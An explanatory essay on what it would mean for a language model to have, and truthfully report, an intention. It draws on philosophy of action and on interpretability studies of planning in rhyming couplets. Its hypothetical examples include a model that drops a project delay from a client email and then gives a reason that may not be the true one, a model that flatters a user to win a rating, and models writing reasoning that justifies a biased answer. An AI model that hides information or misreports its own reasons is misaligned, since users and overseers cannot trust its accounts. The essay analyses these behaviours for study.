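# Explaining the intent behind a generative model's output: what it would mean for a model to have, and report, an intention

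## What it means to ask for the intent behind an output

Generative models produce text, images or other material on request. The most widely used are large language models, which run chat assistants such as ChatGPT. People often ask an assistant why it wrote something, and the answer uses the words people use about themselves, such as "I wanted to help" or "I was trying to be clear." Whether such an answer can be true depends on what happened in the model while it produced the output, and on whether the answer is connected to that process. Philosophers have debated both questions about humans since at least the 1950s.

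A project manager gives a model her notes and asks for a short status email to a client. According to the notes, testing is two weeks late. The draft covers the finished work, the next steps and the date of the next call, but leaves out the delay. When she asks why, the model replies, "To keep it brief."

That reply is the model's stated reason. It is plausible, in that most readers would accept it from a colleague. Nobody can tell from the wording whether it is also faithful, meaning that it matches what actually produced the omission.

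Several different things could have produced the omission. The manager's request for a short email was part of the text the model worked from. The model had also learned from vast amounts of human writing, in which people updating a client may well leave out bad news. During later training, human raters may have preferred short, cheerful drafts, so that training pushed the model toward them. A goal may have been active inside the model as it wrote, such as saving words or keeping the client calm. Or there may have been nothing worth calling a reason, because a sentence about testing was one of several about equally likely continuations and the software happened to draw another.

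Several of these explanations can be true at once. An instruction can give the model a goal, and training can explain why instructions have that effect. Taken at face value, though, "to keep it brief" refers to the goal, which is the hardest of these explanations to check.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple numerical units arranged in layers and joined by connections of adjustable strength. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) gives the standard account of how one works. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, which each layer revises in turn. A mechanism called attention lets the revision at one token use information from earlier tokens, so the network can connect "it" with "class" in a sentence such as "The student chose the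 class because it was easy." The numbers the network computes between input and output are its activations.

The top of the stack outputs a probability for every token that could come next. After "To be or not to", the token "be" gets a very high probability. Software then picks a token, usually by sampling, which is a random draw weighted by those probabilities. It adds the token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. A short email takes a hundred or more of these rounds. Because the draw is random, a second try at the same request can produce an email that mentions the delay.

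The connection strengths come from training. In pretraining, developers adjust them to make the network better at predicting the next token across trillions of words of text and code. The resulting network continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it further on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. This later training produces the assistant character, the consistent persona that says "I" and responds to requests. Many recent models also write reasoning text, which is intermediate working, before they answer.

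When the manager asks why the draft omitted something, the model runs the same procedure again, computing what is likely to come next from an input that now holds her notes, the draft and her question. The answer need not come from whatever produced the omission. It could instead be a good guess at what a careful assistant would say at this point. But attention gives the model access to the activations at earlier tokens, so the computation that produced the draft could also inform the answer. Experiments would be needed to determine whether it did in a given case.

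The fact that a model predicts tokens doesn't show that it has no goals to report. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy, the mistake of treating the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. The inference also leaves out later training, which optimises for things other than prediction. But rejecting it gives no reason to think that a goal was at work in this particular email.

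### Causes, functions and reasons

There are different kinds of explanation for the email, and "to keep it brief" could be any of them. One kind is a cause, which is whatever made the difference to the output. The random draw at the sampling step could have caused the omission, in which case there would be nothing more to explain.

A function is what something is supposed to do, given the history that put it there. Philosophers use this idea to explain how an internal state can be wrong about something. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog whose neural state fires at flies and sometimes at a bee. If the state represents what natural selection kept it for detecting, namely flies, then firing at a bee is an error. There could be no such error if the state represented whatever triggers it, because it would then represent flies-or-bees. Training can give a model's internal states a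 similar history. Suppose raters rewarded short drafts, and training therefore strengthened a state that makes the model drop detail. The state's function would then be to shorten drafts, and it could malfunction, for instance by dropping the one detail the client needed.

A function differs from a reason, which is something that counted, for the agent, in favour of what it did. The heart's function is to pump blood, but it has no reason for pumping. So the model's reply might correctly describe a function (drafts come out short because training favoured short ones) and still be false as an answer to the manager, who wanted to know the model's reason for the omission.

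### What counts as an answer to "Why?"

Elizabeth Anscombe began *Intention* (1957), the book on which most later work on the subject builds, with questions like the manager's. She proposed that intentional actions are those to which a certain sense of "Why?" applies. A person can reject the question by answering "I did not know I was doing that" or by saying that the movement was involuntary. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" gives a cause but not a reason for acting. Someone who answers "For no particular reason" accepts the question but has no reason to offer. If the model had replied that it was unaware of leaving out the delay, it would have been denying that the omission was intentional, whereas answering "No particular reason" would have conceded that it was.

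In her best-known example, a man moves his arm up and down to pump water. By pumping, he replenishes the supply of a house, and because the water is poisoned, he is poisoning the people inside. Each description answers the question "Why?" about the one before it. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, compares the descriptions to nested Russian dolls. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the chain can extend beyond what is happening now, where the answers just express the intention with which the person is acting. If the stated reason is true, the email has a similar chain, in which the model drops the sentence about testing to shorten the draft, and shortens the draft so that the client will read to the end.

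People can't fill in the chain as they please. Anscombe imagines the man at the pump knowing about the poison and protesting that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. She plainly denies that people can settle what their intentions are just by saying so. They must also see what they are doing as a means to their end. Someone who knows the camera is in the basement is not going upstairs to get it. This gives a first rough check on the model's reply. If the model says it cut a ten-word sentence about the delay to be brief, but the draft spends forty words hoping that the client enjoyed the summer, that explanation is doubtful.

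Anscombe's more disputed claim is that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. Her example is a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the list, the man has bought the wrong thing, but if it doesn't match the detective's record, the record is wrong. An agent's knowledge of its own action works like the list, while the detective's kind of knowledge is available to anyone watching.

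It is a useful picture for the email, because it makes the manager's worry precise. If the model's answer comes from reading over the finished draft and inferring a likely aim, it is a detective's record. It may be a good one, but the manager could have written it herself. (A person asked about yesterday's email has to rely on memory, so the comparison is not entirely fair to the model.)

Knowledge without observation is probably not a condition of having intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes Donald Davidson's standard counterexample, in which a man presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. He may be making ten copies intentionally while having no idea whether the tenth is coming through. Anscombe's defenders reply that he does know he is in the course of making ten copies, whatever the state of the last sheet. Paul Grice also objected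 that if deciding to do something includes believing, without prior evidence, that one will do it, then decision is a licence for wishful thinking. If Davidson's example stands, a model could lack this kind of self-knowledge and still have acted with an intention, though its reports of that intention would be unreliable.

### What makes a reason the reason

Anscombe's test does not rule out an answer that fits an action but is not why the agent did it. Davidson's 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (the first essay in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001) centres on this problem. On his account, a reason has two parts, a favourable attitude toward actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. In his example, he flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. Unknown to him, the light also warns a prowler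 that he is at home. Flipping the switch and warning the prowler are the same act under two descriptions, and his reason explains it only under the first.

A man can want to lose weight, think exercise would help, and exercise, yet be exercising for some other reason. Davidson holds that the difference between exercising *and* wanting to lose weight, and exercising *because* he wants to lose weight, is that in the second case the want and the belief cause him to exercise. Part of his argument is that no rival account makes sense of the "because". Philosophers inspired by the later Wittgenstein explained an action by placing it in a larger pattern, but this doesn't identify which of two equally fitting reasons the person acted on.

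People make mistakes about their own motives. Davidson imagines having two motives for poisoning a man called Charles, to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and being wrong about which one made him do it. The model may be in a similar position, since both brevity and a trained tendency toward pleasant news could explain why it omitted the delay. If Davidson is right, the stated reason is true only if brevity caused the omission, however natural that reason sounds. This is easier to test in a model than in a person, because the manager can delete the word "short" from her request, run it fifty times and count how often the output mentions the delay.

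A want and a belief can cause an action without making it intentional, as Davidson himself pointed out. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, quotes his later example of a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His want and belief caused him to let go, but he did not do so intentionally. They have to cause the action in the right way, and there is no generally accepted account of what that way is. Something similar could happen with the email. Suppose the instruction to be short made the model write in a breezy style, and breezy emails seldom contain bad news. The aim of brevity would then have caused the omission, even though the model cut nothing to save words. The fifty reruns would not reveal this, because the email would still mention the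 delay whenever the instruction was removed.

### Intending, and doing something intentionally

Davidson at first thought that "the intention with which" someone acts only redescribes the act by giving its reason, and doesn't refer to any state of the person. He later gave this up. A person can intend to write a book review before even opening the book, when there is no act to redescribe. In the introduction to his essays, he says that intending to act turned out to be harder to understand than acting intentionally or acting with an intention, and that both depend on it.

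Michael Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, starts with intending. He argues that people are planning creatures who settle matters in advance, which guides their later conduct and lets them coordinate their own actions and work with others. An intention settles what an agent will do and guides the agent in doing it. A belief is about how things are, and a desire makes something attractive without settling what to do. Someone can reasonably want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing there is time for only one, but it would be irrational to intend both. An agent also looks for means to carry out an intention and resists reconsidering it without good reason. This resistance, together with the exclusion of rival options, makes up the commitment in an intention.

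Bratman's account requires more than an inclination for the omission in the email to count as intended. If the model had settled on the omission before writing the first line, that decision should have shaped the lines before the gap, for instance by keeping any mention of testing out of the opening. If the model never settled on it, it had only an inclination that happened to prevail at one token.

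*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), a conference abstract, disputes Bratman's claims that forming an intention comes before planning, ends deliberation, and shifts the agent from thinking about ends to thinking about means. The objection is based on reinforcement learning, the theory of how agents learn from the outcomes of their choices. If the criticism holds, a system that doesn't decide first and plan afterwards could still have intentions.

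Philosophers disagree more fundamentally about whether intention is a state at all. Anscombe denied that calling an act intentional mentions any extra feature of it. Millgram reconstructs one of her arguments: if an intention were a separate item added to neutral behaviour, it could be added under any description, and chopping vegetables could turn out to be part of a commute. He doubts that this would persuade anyone like Bratman, and he seems right, because a state that steers behaviour has to fit that behaviour. Most philosophers of action now treat intention as a mental state, which implies that something in a model's activations should have guided the draft. On Anscombe's view, no single state would be the intention, which lies instead in the order of the whole performance, in what was done for the sake of what.

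Bratman's video game example is meant to show that a person can do something intentionally without intending to do it. A player has two games running, one for each hand, and in each he tries to guide a missile to a target. He knows the games are linked so that he cannot hit both targets, but each shot is hard, and trying for both improves his odds of hitting one. He hits the first target through skill, as he was trying to, so he hits it intentionally. If that required intending to hit it, then by symmetry he also intended to hit the second, and he would be irrational for intending two things he knows to be incompatible. But his strategy is not irrational. Bratman concludes that the player hit the target intentionally without intending to hit it, and that he intended something like trying for each. Bratman's critics prefer to say that the player intended to hit both, and that the rule against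 inconsistent intentions has exceptions.

The manager's one question about the email therefore contains several. One is whether the model intended to leave out the delay, in the sense of having decided to. Another is whether it left out the delay intentionally, perhaps as one of several cuts, without a plan for that sentence in particular. A third is what further intention it had in cutting, such as brevity. The client also now has a false picture of the project. In an example from the *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry, a man paid to pump water for a household learns that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. The entry counts him as poisoning the household intentionally, though he never intended to harm them. So "To keep it brief" could be true and still not settle whether the model misled the client intentionally.

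### Having an intention and reporting one

Even people can believe they are resolved to do something when they are not. John Schwenkler, in *Intention as Belief*, discusses Harry Frankfurt's observation that a man torn between two courses may decide on one and sincerely believe that he has ended his ambivalence, then find at the critical moment that the decision does not move him. Schwenkler still holds that, in the central case, intending to do something is the same as believing one will do it. But his defence depends on the belief growing out of the person's own reasoning about what to do. A model's reply about its intention, generated after the draft is finished and with the draft as input, need not come from any reasoning about what to write.

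So "did the model have an intention?" and "does its report describe it?" need separate answers. The email can illustrate all four combinations.

| What happened during drafting | What the model replies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An aim of saving words guided the cut | "To keep it brief" | An intention, correctly reported |
| An aim of keeping the client calm guided the cut | "To keep it brief" | An intention, misreported |
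| No aim bore on the omission; a common pattern in business emails carried through | "To keep it brief" | No intention, but a report of one |
| The same as in the row above | "I wasn't aiming at anything by leaving it out" | No intention, and none reported |

The manager sees the same words in the first three rows. The third row is confabulation, a sincere-sounding account made up after the fact, which psychologists also find in people. Some philosophers hold that a model can only be in the bottom two rows, because it has no intentions to report. The second row is the most worrying, because the model has an aim that its user would want to know about and the stated reason hides it. This could happen without lying if the model has no access to its own aim and gives the most ordinary answer.

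The answer in the first row could be true by luck. Suppose the model did aim for brevity, but said so only because people usually give brevity as the reason for leaving things out of emails. It would then have said "to keep it brief" even if its aim had been to keep the client calm. Its report is therefore not grounded, because a grounded report would have been different if the state it describes had been different.

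## Plans that form inside a model before it writes

The model can report an intention about the email only if it had one. On Bratman's account, having one would require an internal state that was active before the gap and shaped the sentences leading up to it. Researchers have looked for such states mostly in rhyming verse, where it is easy to identify the goal and the point in the text where it has to take effect.

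### Finding a goal before it takes effect

The simplest method is probing. A researcher records the activations at one point in a text, such as the end of a line, and trains a small classifier on them to predict a word the model will write later. Accurate predictions show that the activations contain information about that word, but the model may not be using it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, though writing the sequence takes no planning.

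To test whether the information matters, researchers change it and see what the model writes. In activation patching, they overwrite the activations at one point with those from a different text. In steering, they add a chosen pattern to the activations. This is often a feature, a pattern that tends to go with a single concept, such as rabbits. Researchers find features by training a second network to break the model's activations down into a small number of these patterns.

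Hanna and Ameisen say that a model plans only if a state representing a later word causes the model both to write that word (forward planning) and to write earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). Many cases that look like planning don't meet the second condition. A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already have a state representing Austin, and that state may be why it later writes "Austin". But the state probably didn't cause the model to write "is" in between, because the model could have predicted that word without representing the city.

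### The carrot and the rabbit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave their company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised, writing a sensible line word by word and finding a rhyme only at the end, or it could have picked an ending first and written toward it. The researchers expected improvisation.

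The researchers traced much of the model's choice of "rabbit" back to the line break, before it had written any of the second line. Features for the closing sound of "grab it" had activated features for words that share that sound, including "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model tended to end on "habit" instead, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, the line often ended in "green". The same changes made at other tokens had no effect. Across 25 other poems, adding a "rabbit" or "green" feature at the line break produced the chosen ending 70% of the time.

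The "rabbit" feature also affected the words in between by activating features associated with comparisons, which made the model more likely to write "like a". When the team suppressed "rabbit", the comparison disappeared too. So this couplet passes both of Hanna and Ameisen's tests. It is unclear how typical the couplet is, because the team found features for planned words in only about half the poems it examined. Either the method missed some or the model doesn't always plan. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) add in *What's the Plan?* that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, which outsiders cannot check.

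Anthropic has since repeated the experiment on a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two networks, one that turns an activation into a written description and one that turns a description back into an activation. The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They then turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference between the two to the model's own activations at the line break. When they added a large enough multiple of this difference, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings. The most common endings became "mouse", as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", and "house",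 which appeared about equally often.

The edit worked in about half of the attempts, and some of the lines were strange, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". A more direct test, replacing the activation outright with one built from the edited description, did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme, although it consistently produced "mouse" in 3.5 Haiku. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan in Opus may matter most at a different layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the rebuilt activation was too imprecise. The state at the line break seems to influence the ending in both models, but the evidence is weaker for Opus.

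Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it". The only purpose of choosing an ending in advance was to rhyme, but the model often wrote a line leading to the new word. A person about to end the couplet on "mouse" would probably notice that it defeated that purpose. Steering is artificial and may overpower any check the model has, but these experiments show no sign of such a check.

### How far ahead models plan

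Most of the later work uses open models, whose internals anyone can inspect. The shortest plans reach one word ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable connection strengths). The two smallest always chose "a", and only the largest reliably chose "an" where it was needed. Switching off the "accountant" features made models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying those features by five made the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models much better at it. The smaller models could find the answer and still get the grammar before it wrong. In a similar task, they could work out that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog".

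The same models planned much less when they wrote couplets, beginning the second line with little preparation. Near the end of that line, features marking the approaching line break made the model attend to the first line and copy its rhyme sound. This is close to the improvisation that the Anthropic team had expected from Haiku. When Hanna and Ameisen swapped the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models ended on the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so there was some forward planning. But the words leading up to the new rhyme made it no easier to reach than the original words did. In a minority of couplets, the largest model activated a feature for a particular word slightly before writing it, such as "night" before "in the night".

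Maar and colleagues reach a more positive conclusion from tests on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the average activations for first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another, and added the difference at a single token at the end of a new first line. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", Google's Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test whether the middle of the second line had prepared for its ending, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the last word again. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance. Steering toward a different answer to a question also shifted the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models.

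These findings conflict less than they seem to. Maar and colleagues test whether the middle of the line leans toward the rhyme at all when the first line is hidden. Hanna and Ameisen test whether the new middle helps produce the rhyme while they are still steering the model toward it, and the steering alone may account for most of the effect. A weak tendency to prepare an ending could therefore be detectable in the first experiment but not in the second. I think small models prepare their endings a little but seldom rearrange a whole line around them.

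It is also unclear what the steering changes. In most of the 23 models, it worked well only at the last word of the first line. That word already fixes the rhyme, so changing its activations may just make the model treat the line as if it had ended differently. If so, the experiment shows that the rhyme word affects what the model writes, but not that a separate state represents the goal.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested for a separate state at the line break in three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. A probe could read the coming rhyme there, and it did so better in the larger models. The researchers then replaced the activations at the line break with ones from a line that had a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this moved the ending to the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples. In every other model it did almost nothing, although the same operation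 on the rhyme word worked well in most of them. These models had the information at the line break but did not use it. Size alone can't explain the difference, since Llama 3.1 70B is more than twice as big as the Gemma model. The replacement test used only five pairs of prompts, so the 63% is a rough figure.

Ma and Rui also probed ordinary text. Their probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies at predicting the token eight positions ahead, which is about the distance from a line break to the rhyme. An email is more like this text than like a couplet, so evidence that models plan rhymes is not much evidence that they plan emails. The model may still have had an aim such as brevity, because the probes could have missed a plan stored in a more complicated form, and such an aim needn't involve any particular word.

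Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is so patchy because pretraining creates little pressure to plan. In pretraining, a model predicts each token from the real text before it. If it fails to predict "an", it still sees "an" in the text when it predicts the next word, so the failure does not make "accountant" any harder to predict. Reinforcement learning on text that the model wrote itself may create more pressure to plan, because a bad early choice can spoil the result and lower the reward. Maar and colleagues did find higher planning scores in models that had gone through later training than in their base versions.

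### States that represent a task

Eric Todd and colleagues found another candidate for an intention, a state that represents a task. Given the words "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a capable model will usually continue with "down", even without instructions to produce opposites. Todd and colleagues found that a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, carries the task in prompts like this. They combined the average outputs of these heads into one list of numbers, called a function vector. When they inserted the antonym vector into a model processing only the word "common", the model wrote "rare". Other function vectors made models translate English into Spanish or name a country's capital.

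The antonym vector triggers an operation that gives different words for different inputs, rather than standing for a particular word such as "down" or "rare". In this respect, it resembles the aim of keeping an email short, which many drafts could satisfy, more than the "rabbit" feature does.

### Checking the candidates against five marks

*Intention Collapse* (2026) uses "intention" for the whole internal state that a speaker or model turns into language, and stresses that many such states can produce the same sentence. So the draft of the email alone can't reveal which aim produced it. But this definition gives every output an intention, including one that no aim guided.

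Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, uses a stricter standard. He checks features like "rabbit" and function vectors for five properties that philosophers associate with intentions. In AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams*, he says the results are mixed and doubts that the question has a clear yes or no answer. His abstract on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page notes that belief-like states in models have had much more attention than intention-like ones.

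#### Directive function

An intention is a directive representation, which means its function is to bring something about. In Williams's example, someone who believes there is beer in the fridge should give up the belief if they find none, whereas someone who intends to put beer there should go and get some. Anscombe's shopping list and the detective's record differ in the same way.

Both candidates direct the model's output in the sense that activating them produces a particular result. But a state can have an effect without having the function of producing it, and philosophers disagree about whether a state's history matters to what it represents. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, surveys theories that explain what a state represents by the information it carries, its causes, or how its structure mirrors the world. It also covers teleosemantic theories, which usually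 explain representation by what some process selected the state to do, as in the example of the frog and the flies.

If a state's function depends on what training selected it for, pretraining is a problem, because it selects for predicting text that somebody else wrote. A "rabbit" state that emerged in pretraining may have the function of predicting how a poet's line will end. When the same network later writes a poem, the state helps produce the ending, but this could be a side effect. If the line then ends in "habit", a predictive state was wrong, whereas a directive state just wasn't carried out. Training that rewards the model's own poems could change the state's function by strengthening it because of the endings it produces. Williams therefore thinks that some models may have directive states in the full sense, while others only have states with directive effects.

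In the email example, this is the difference between aiming at brevity and predicting what the writer of a brief email would leave out. Both could produce the same draft, but "to keep it brief" gives the model's own reason only if the model was aiming at brevity. Someone could argue, without appealing to training, that models are artefacts, and that an artefact's parts get their functions from the purposes of the people who deploy it. On that view, a state that helps a chatbot write on request could be directive even if pretraining alone had produced it.

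When a state occurs may also matter. A model processes the whole prompt before it writes, and Williams notes that a function vector active at that stage may only represent the kind of examples in the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen found that their "accountant" features seemed simply to represent the word, whether or not the model was planning to write it. So a feature that guides what the model writes in one place could merely describe the text in another.

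#### Distance in time

People can intend to snap their fingers now or to retire in thirty years. Williams thinks both candidates match this variety fairly well because they take effect at varying distances, but he leaves open how far the range extends. The couplet studies suggest it is short. "Rabbit" is only the seventh word after the line break, and Hanna and Ameisen found that even their largest model rarely planned several tokens ahead.

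#### Abstraction

A dancer may intend an exact movement, while someone who intends to get a well-paid job has settled almost none of the details. Models also have states at different levels of generality, from a feature for "rabbit" to one for a rhyme sound to a vector for opposites. Williams again reaches a fairly favourable verdict.

Function vectors may be less abstract than they look, though. Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted them from open-ended and multiple-choice versions of tasks that target the same concept. The vectors from the two formats were nearly orthogonal, meaning they pointed in almost unrelated directions. By contrast, a person who intends to give the opposite of a word has the same intention however the question is laid out. Opielka and colleagues also found "concept vectors" that are more stable across formats, so models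 may also represent the concept more abstractly.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object to matching internal states to categories such as intention. They think the methods are too fragile and that interpretation should start from behaviour. The fact that the vector changes with format gives them some support. But a reader who sees only the finished couplet cannot tell whether the model planned it or improvised.

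#### Planning

Someone who intends to go on holiday has to find means, such as buying tickets, and avoid plans that would clash with the trip. The couplet provides good evidence that the model finds means to an end. The rhyme sound activates words that would fit it, and "rabbit" activates a comparison that leads up to that word. The research on function vectors did not look for such relations between means and ends, so Williams finds the case for planning strongest in the couplet.

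These models show little sign of a general planning system, however. Hanna and Ameisen found separate mechanisms for choosing articles and for completing couplets. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry a rhyme contribute little when a model answers questions. Bratman's theory requires all of a person's intentions to fit together, but these models seem to have learned separate techniques for rhymes and articles.

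#### Commitment

Williams thinks both candidates fit worst here. An intention is supposed to settle which of several options the agent will pursue. At the line break, the features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active together, and both influence the words that follow, but they don't settle how the couplet ends. If the model wrote the couplet ten times, Williams says, it might end on "rabbit" seven times and on something else the other three.

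Random sampling is only part of the reason. If the software always took the most probable token, the model would write the same line every time, but both features would still be active at the line break. The rule for picking tokens, rather than any state of the model, would have settled which line it wrote. Williams allows that researchers may yet find a state that settles this. But he suspects that the problem is more fundamental, because these networks always have many features active at once, and biasing the output is good enough for the tasks they perform.

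The model at the line break resembles the player in Bratman's video game, who intentionally hits one of two targets that cannot both be hit, without having intended to hit that one. Similarly, a state aimed at "rabbit" could guide the line without the model ever intending to write "rabbit". Even in this case, the best-studied example of planning, a model that later explained the ending by saying "I had decided on 'rabbit'" would then be overstating what happened.

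Commitment also involves not reconsidering without good reason. The activations at the line break persist because a model of this kind does not recompute them as the text grows. Later tokens can use or ignore them but cannot change them. This doesn't show that the model resists reconsidering its ending, since nothing has prompted it to reconsider. A proper test would involve giving the model good and bad reasons, partway through the line, to change its ending and checking which ones had an effect. None of these couplet studies did this.

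People presumably also have rival options in mind before they decide, so finding both words active at the line break may only show that the model had not yet chosen between them. Once it has written "His hunger was like a starving", "habit" is very unlikely because it barely fits the words before it.

### Agents that write their plans down

Text can therefore settle some decisions that activations leave open, and AI agents rely on this heavily. An agent is a model that works through a long task in many steps, such as editing files and running programs. Many agents write a plan or a to-do list at the start and consult it as they go. Maar and colleagues call this explicit planning, in contrast to implicit planning in the activations.

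Suppose an agent can fix a bug by patching one function or by rewriting the whole module. Both options may be active while it drafts the plan. But once it has written "patch the function", every later step starts from text that contains this choice and may not mention the rewrite at all. Writing the choice down is much closer to settling a question than having "rabbit" and "habit" active together. A written plan can also cover hours of work, leave details open and generate smaller tasks, so it does better than the "rabbit" feature on distance, abstraction and planning.

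It is less clear whether the agent would resist reconsidering. It may follow its list only because nothing has diverted it. Someone committed to a plan ignores a slightly more attractive option but reconsiders when the plan turns out to be impossible. An agent could fail by dropping the plan at the first distraction or by continuing with steps that no longer make sense. To test this, researchers could run the same task many times, with a distraction in some runs and an obstacle that makes the plan impossible in others. They could also edit the list between steps. If the agent carried on as before, the list would not have been guiding it.

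Maar and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers biased models toward a wrong answer and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. The answer presumably influenced the text before the reasoning reached it. An agent's written plan could well arise in the same way, as a presentable way to reach an outcome that its activations already favoured.

Even a plan that guides the agent may not answer the manager's question. If the agent had written "send the client a short update" on its list, that would be good evidence that it was committed to being brief. It would not show that the agent had already decided to leave out the delay, because it would still have chosen what to cut while writing the email.

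## Inferring an intention from what a model does

An observer can also try to infer a model's intention from what it does, without examining the network's internals or asking the model, as people often do with one another. If Alice waters her plants every evening but stays indoors whenever it rains, she probably waters them to make them grow and not because she likes being in the garden. Her staying indoors on rainy evenings suggests this, since the watering alone would fit either explanation.

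Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use this kind of reasoning to define the intention with which an agent acts. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been at least as good for it, had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay regardless, Bob would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If something else were going to destroy the car, he would still start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, although he foresaw that the fire would.

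### What changes when an outcome is guaranteed

Suppose a user shows a chat model her business plan, and the model can either flatter her or give a plain answer. A high rating is worth 10 to the model, and an inaccuracy is worth −2. Flattery leads to both outcomes and a plain answer leads to neither, so the model flatters her. An observer who knew these values could suppose that one of the outcomes was guaranteed whichever answer the model gave, compare the two answers again, and then do the same for the other outcome.

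| Situation | Flattery | Plain answer | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing guaranteed | 10 − 2 = 8 | 0 | Flattery |
| High rating guaranteed | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 | Plain answer |
| Inaccuracy guaranteed | 10 − 2 = 8 | −2 | Flattery |

If the rating is guaranteed, the plain answer scores 10 and flattery scores 8, so the model intended to get the rating. If the inaccuracy is guaranteed, flattery still scores 8 and the plain answer scores −2, so the inaccuracy was a side effect.

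If both outcomes were guaranteed, the two answers would tie at 8, and a tie is enough to meet the definition. The inaccuracy would then count as intended just because it came along with the rating. Ward and colleagues prevent this by requiring that no smaller set of guaranteed outcomes would have been enough. They need sets of outcomes because an agent can have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. A donor may want to help people, look generous and pay less tax, but may prefer to keep her money if she would get only one of these benefits. She intends all three, but she doesn't intend to be added to the charity's mailing list, which will also happen if she donates.

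In symbols, π is the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and π′ is another policy it could have followed. U is the total value of the results to the agent, and E is the average over chance events. The agent intends the outcomes in a set Y if, for some π′,

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

and no smaller set passes the same test. For the rating, this gives 8 ≤ 10, which is true. For the inaccuracy it gives 8 ≤ −2, which is false.

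The full definition also leaves out lucky results. Ward and colleagues imagine a recommendation system that shows addictive videos to keep people watching. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, and the system gets its reward whatever it shows. The system intends to keep people watching only when its choice makes a difference.

The calculation uses the agent's own beliefs about what leads to what. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis didn't intend this death, because he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle. Davidson has a similar example of a climber whose wish to be rid of another man makes his hand slip.

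### Testing language models this way

An observer can't look up what a rating is worth to a real model, so Ward and colleagues give a second version of the definition that needs only behaviour. The observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent then changes its policy. They prove that this version agrees with the original if the agent always finds the best policy, however the situation changes, and departs from its usual policy only when it gains from the change. Without those conditions, the behavioural version is very permissive. A thermostat would count as intending to warm the room, because it stops heating once sunshine has warmed it. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a broad range of systems and say it fits a system better the more that system behaves like a rational agent.

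They first apply it to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the researchers put a coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level, so it had not been running there to get the coin. Another agent, which had trained with coins in many places, no longer headed for the end when given a coin at the start, which suggests it had intended to get the coin. Both agents would have looked equally good at collecting coins on the original levels.

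Ward and colleagues fixed outcomes for the language model GPT-4 by adding a sentence to the prompt. When a user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not attempt self-treatment. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. On the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended its first reply to get the user to seek help.

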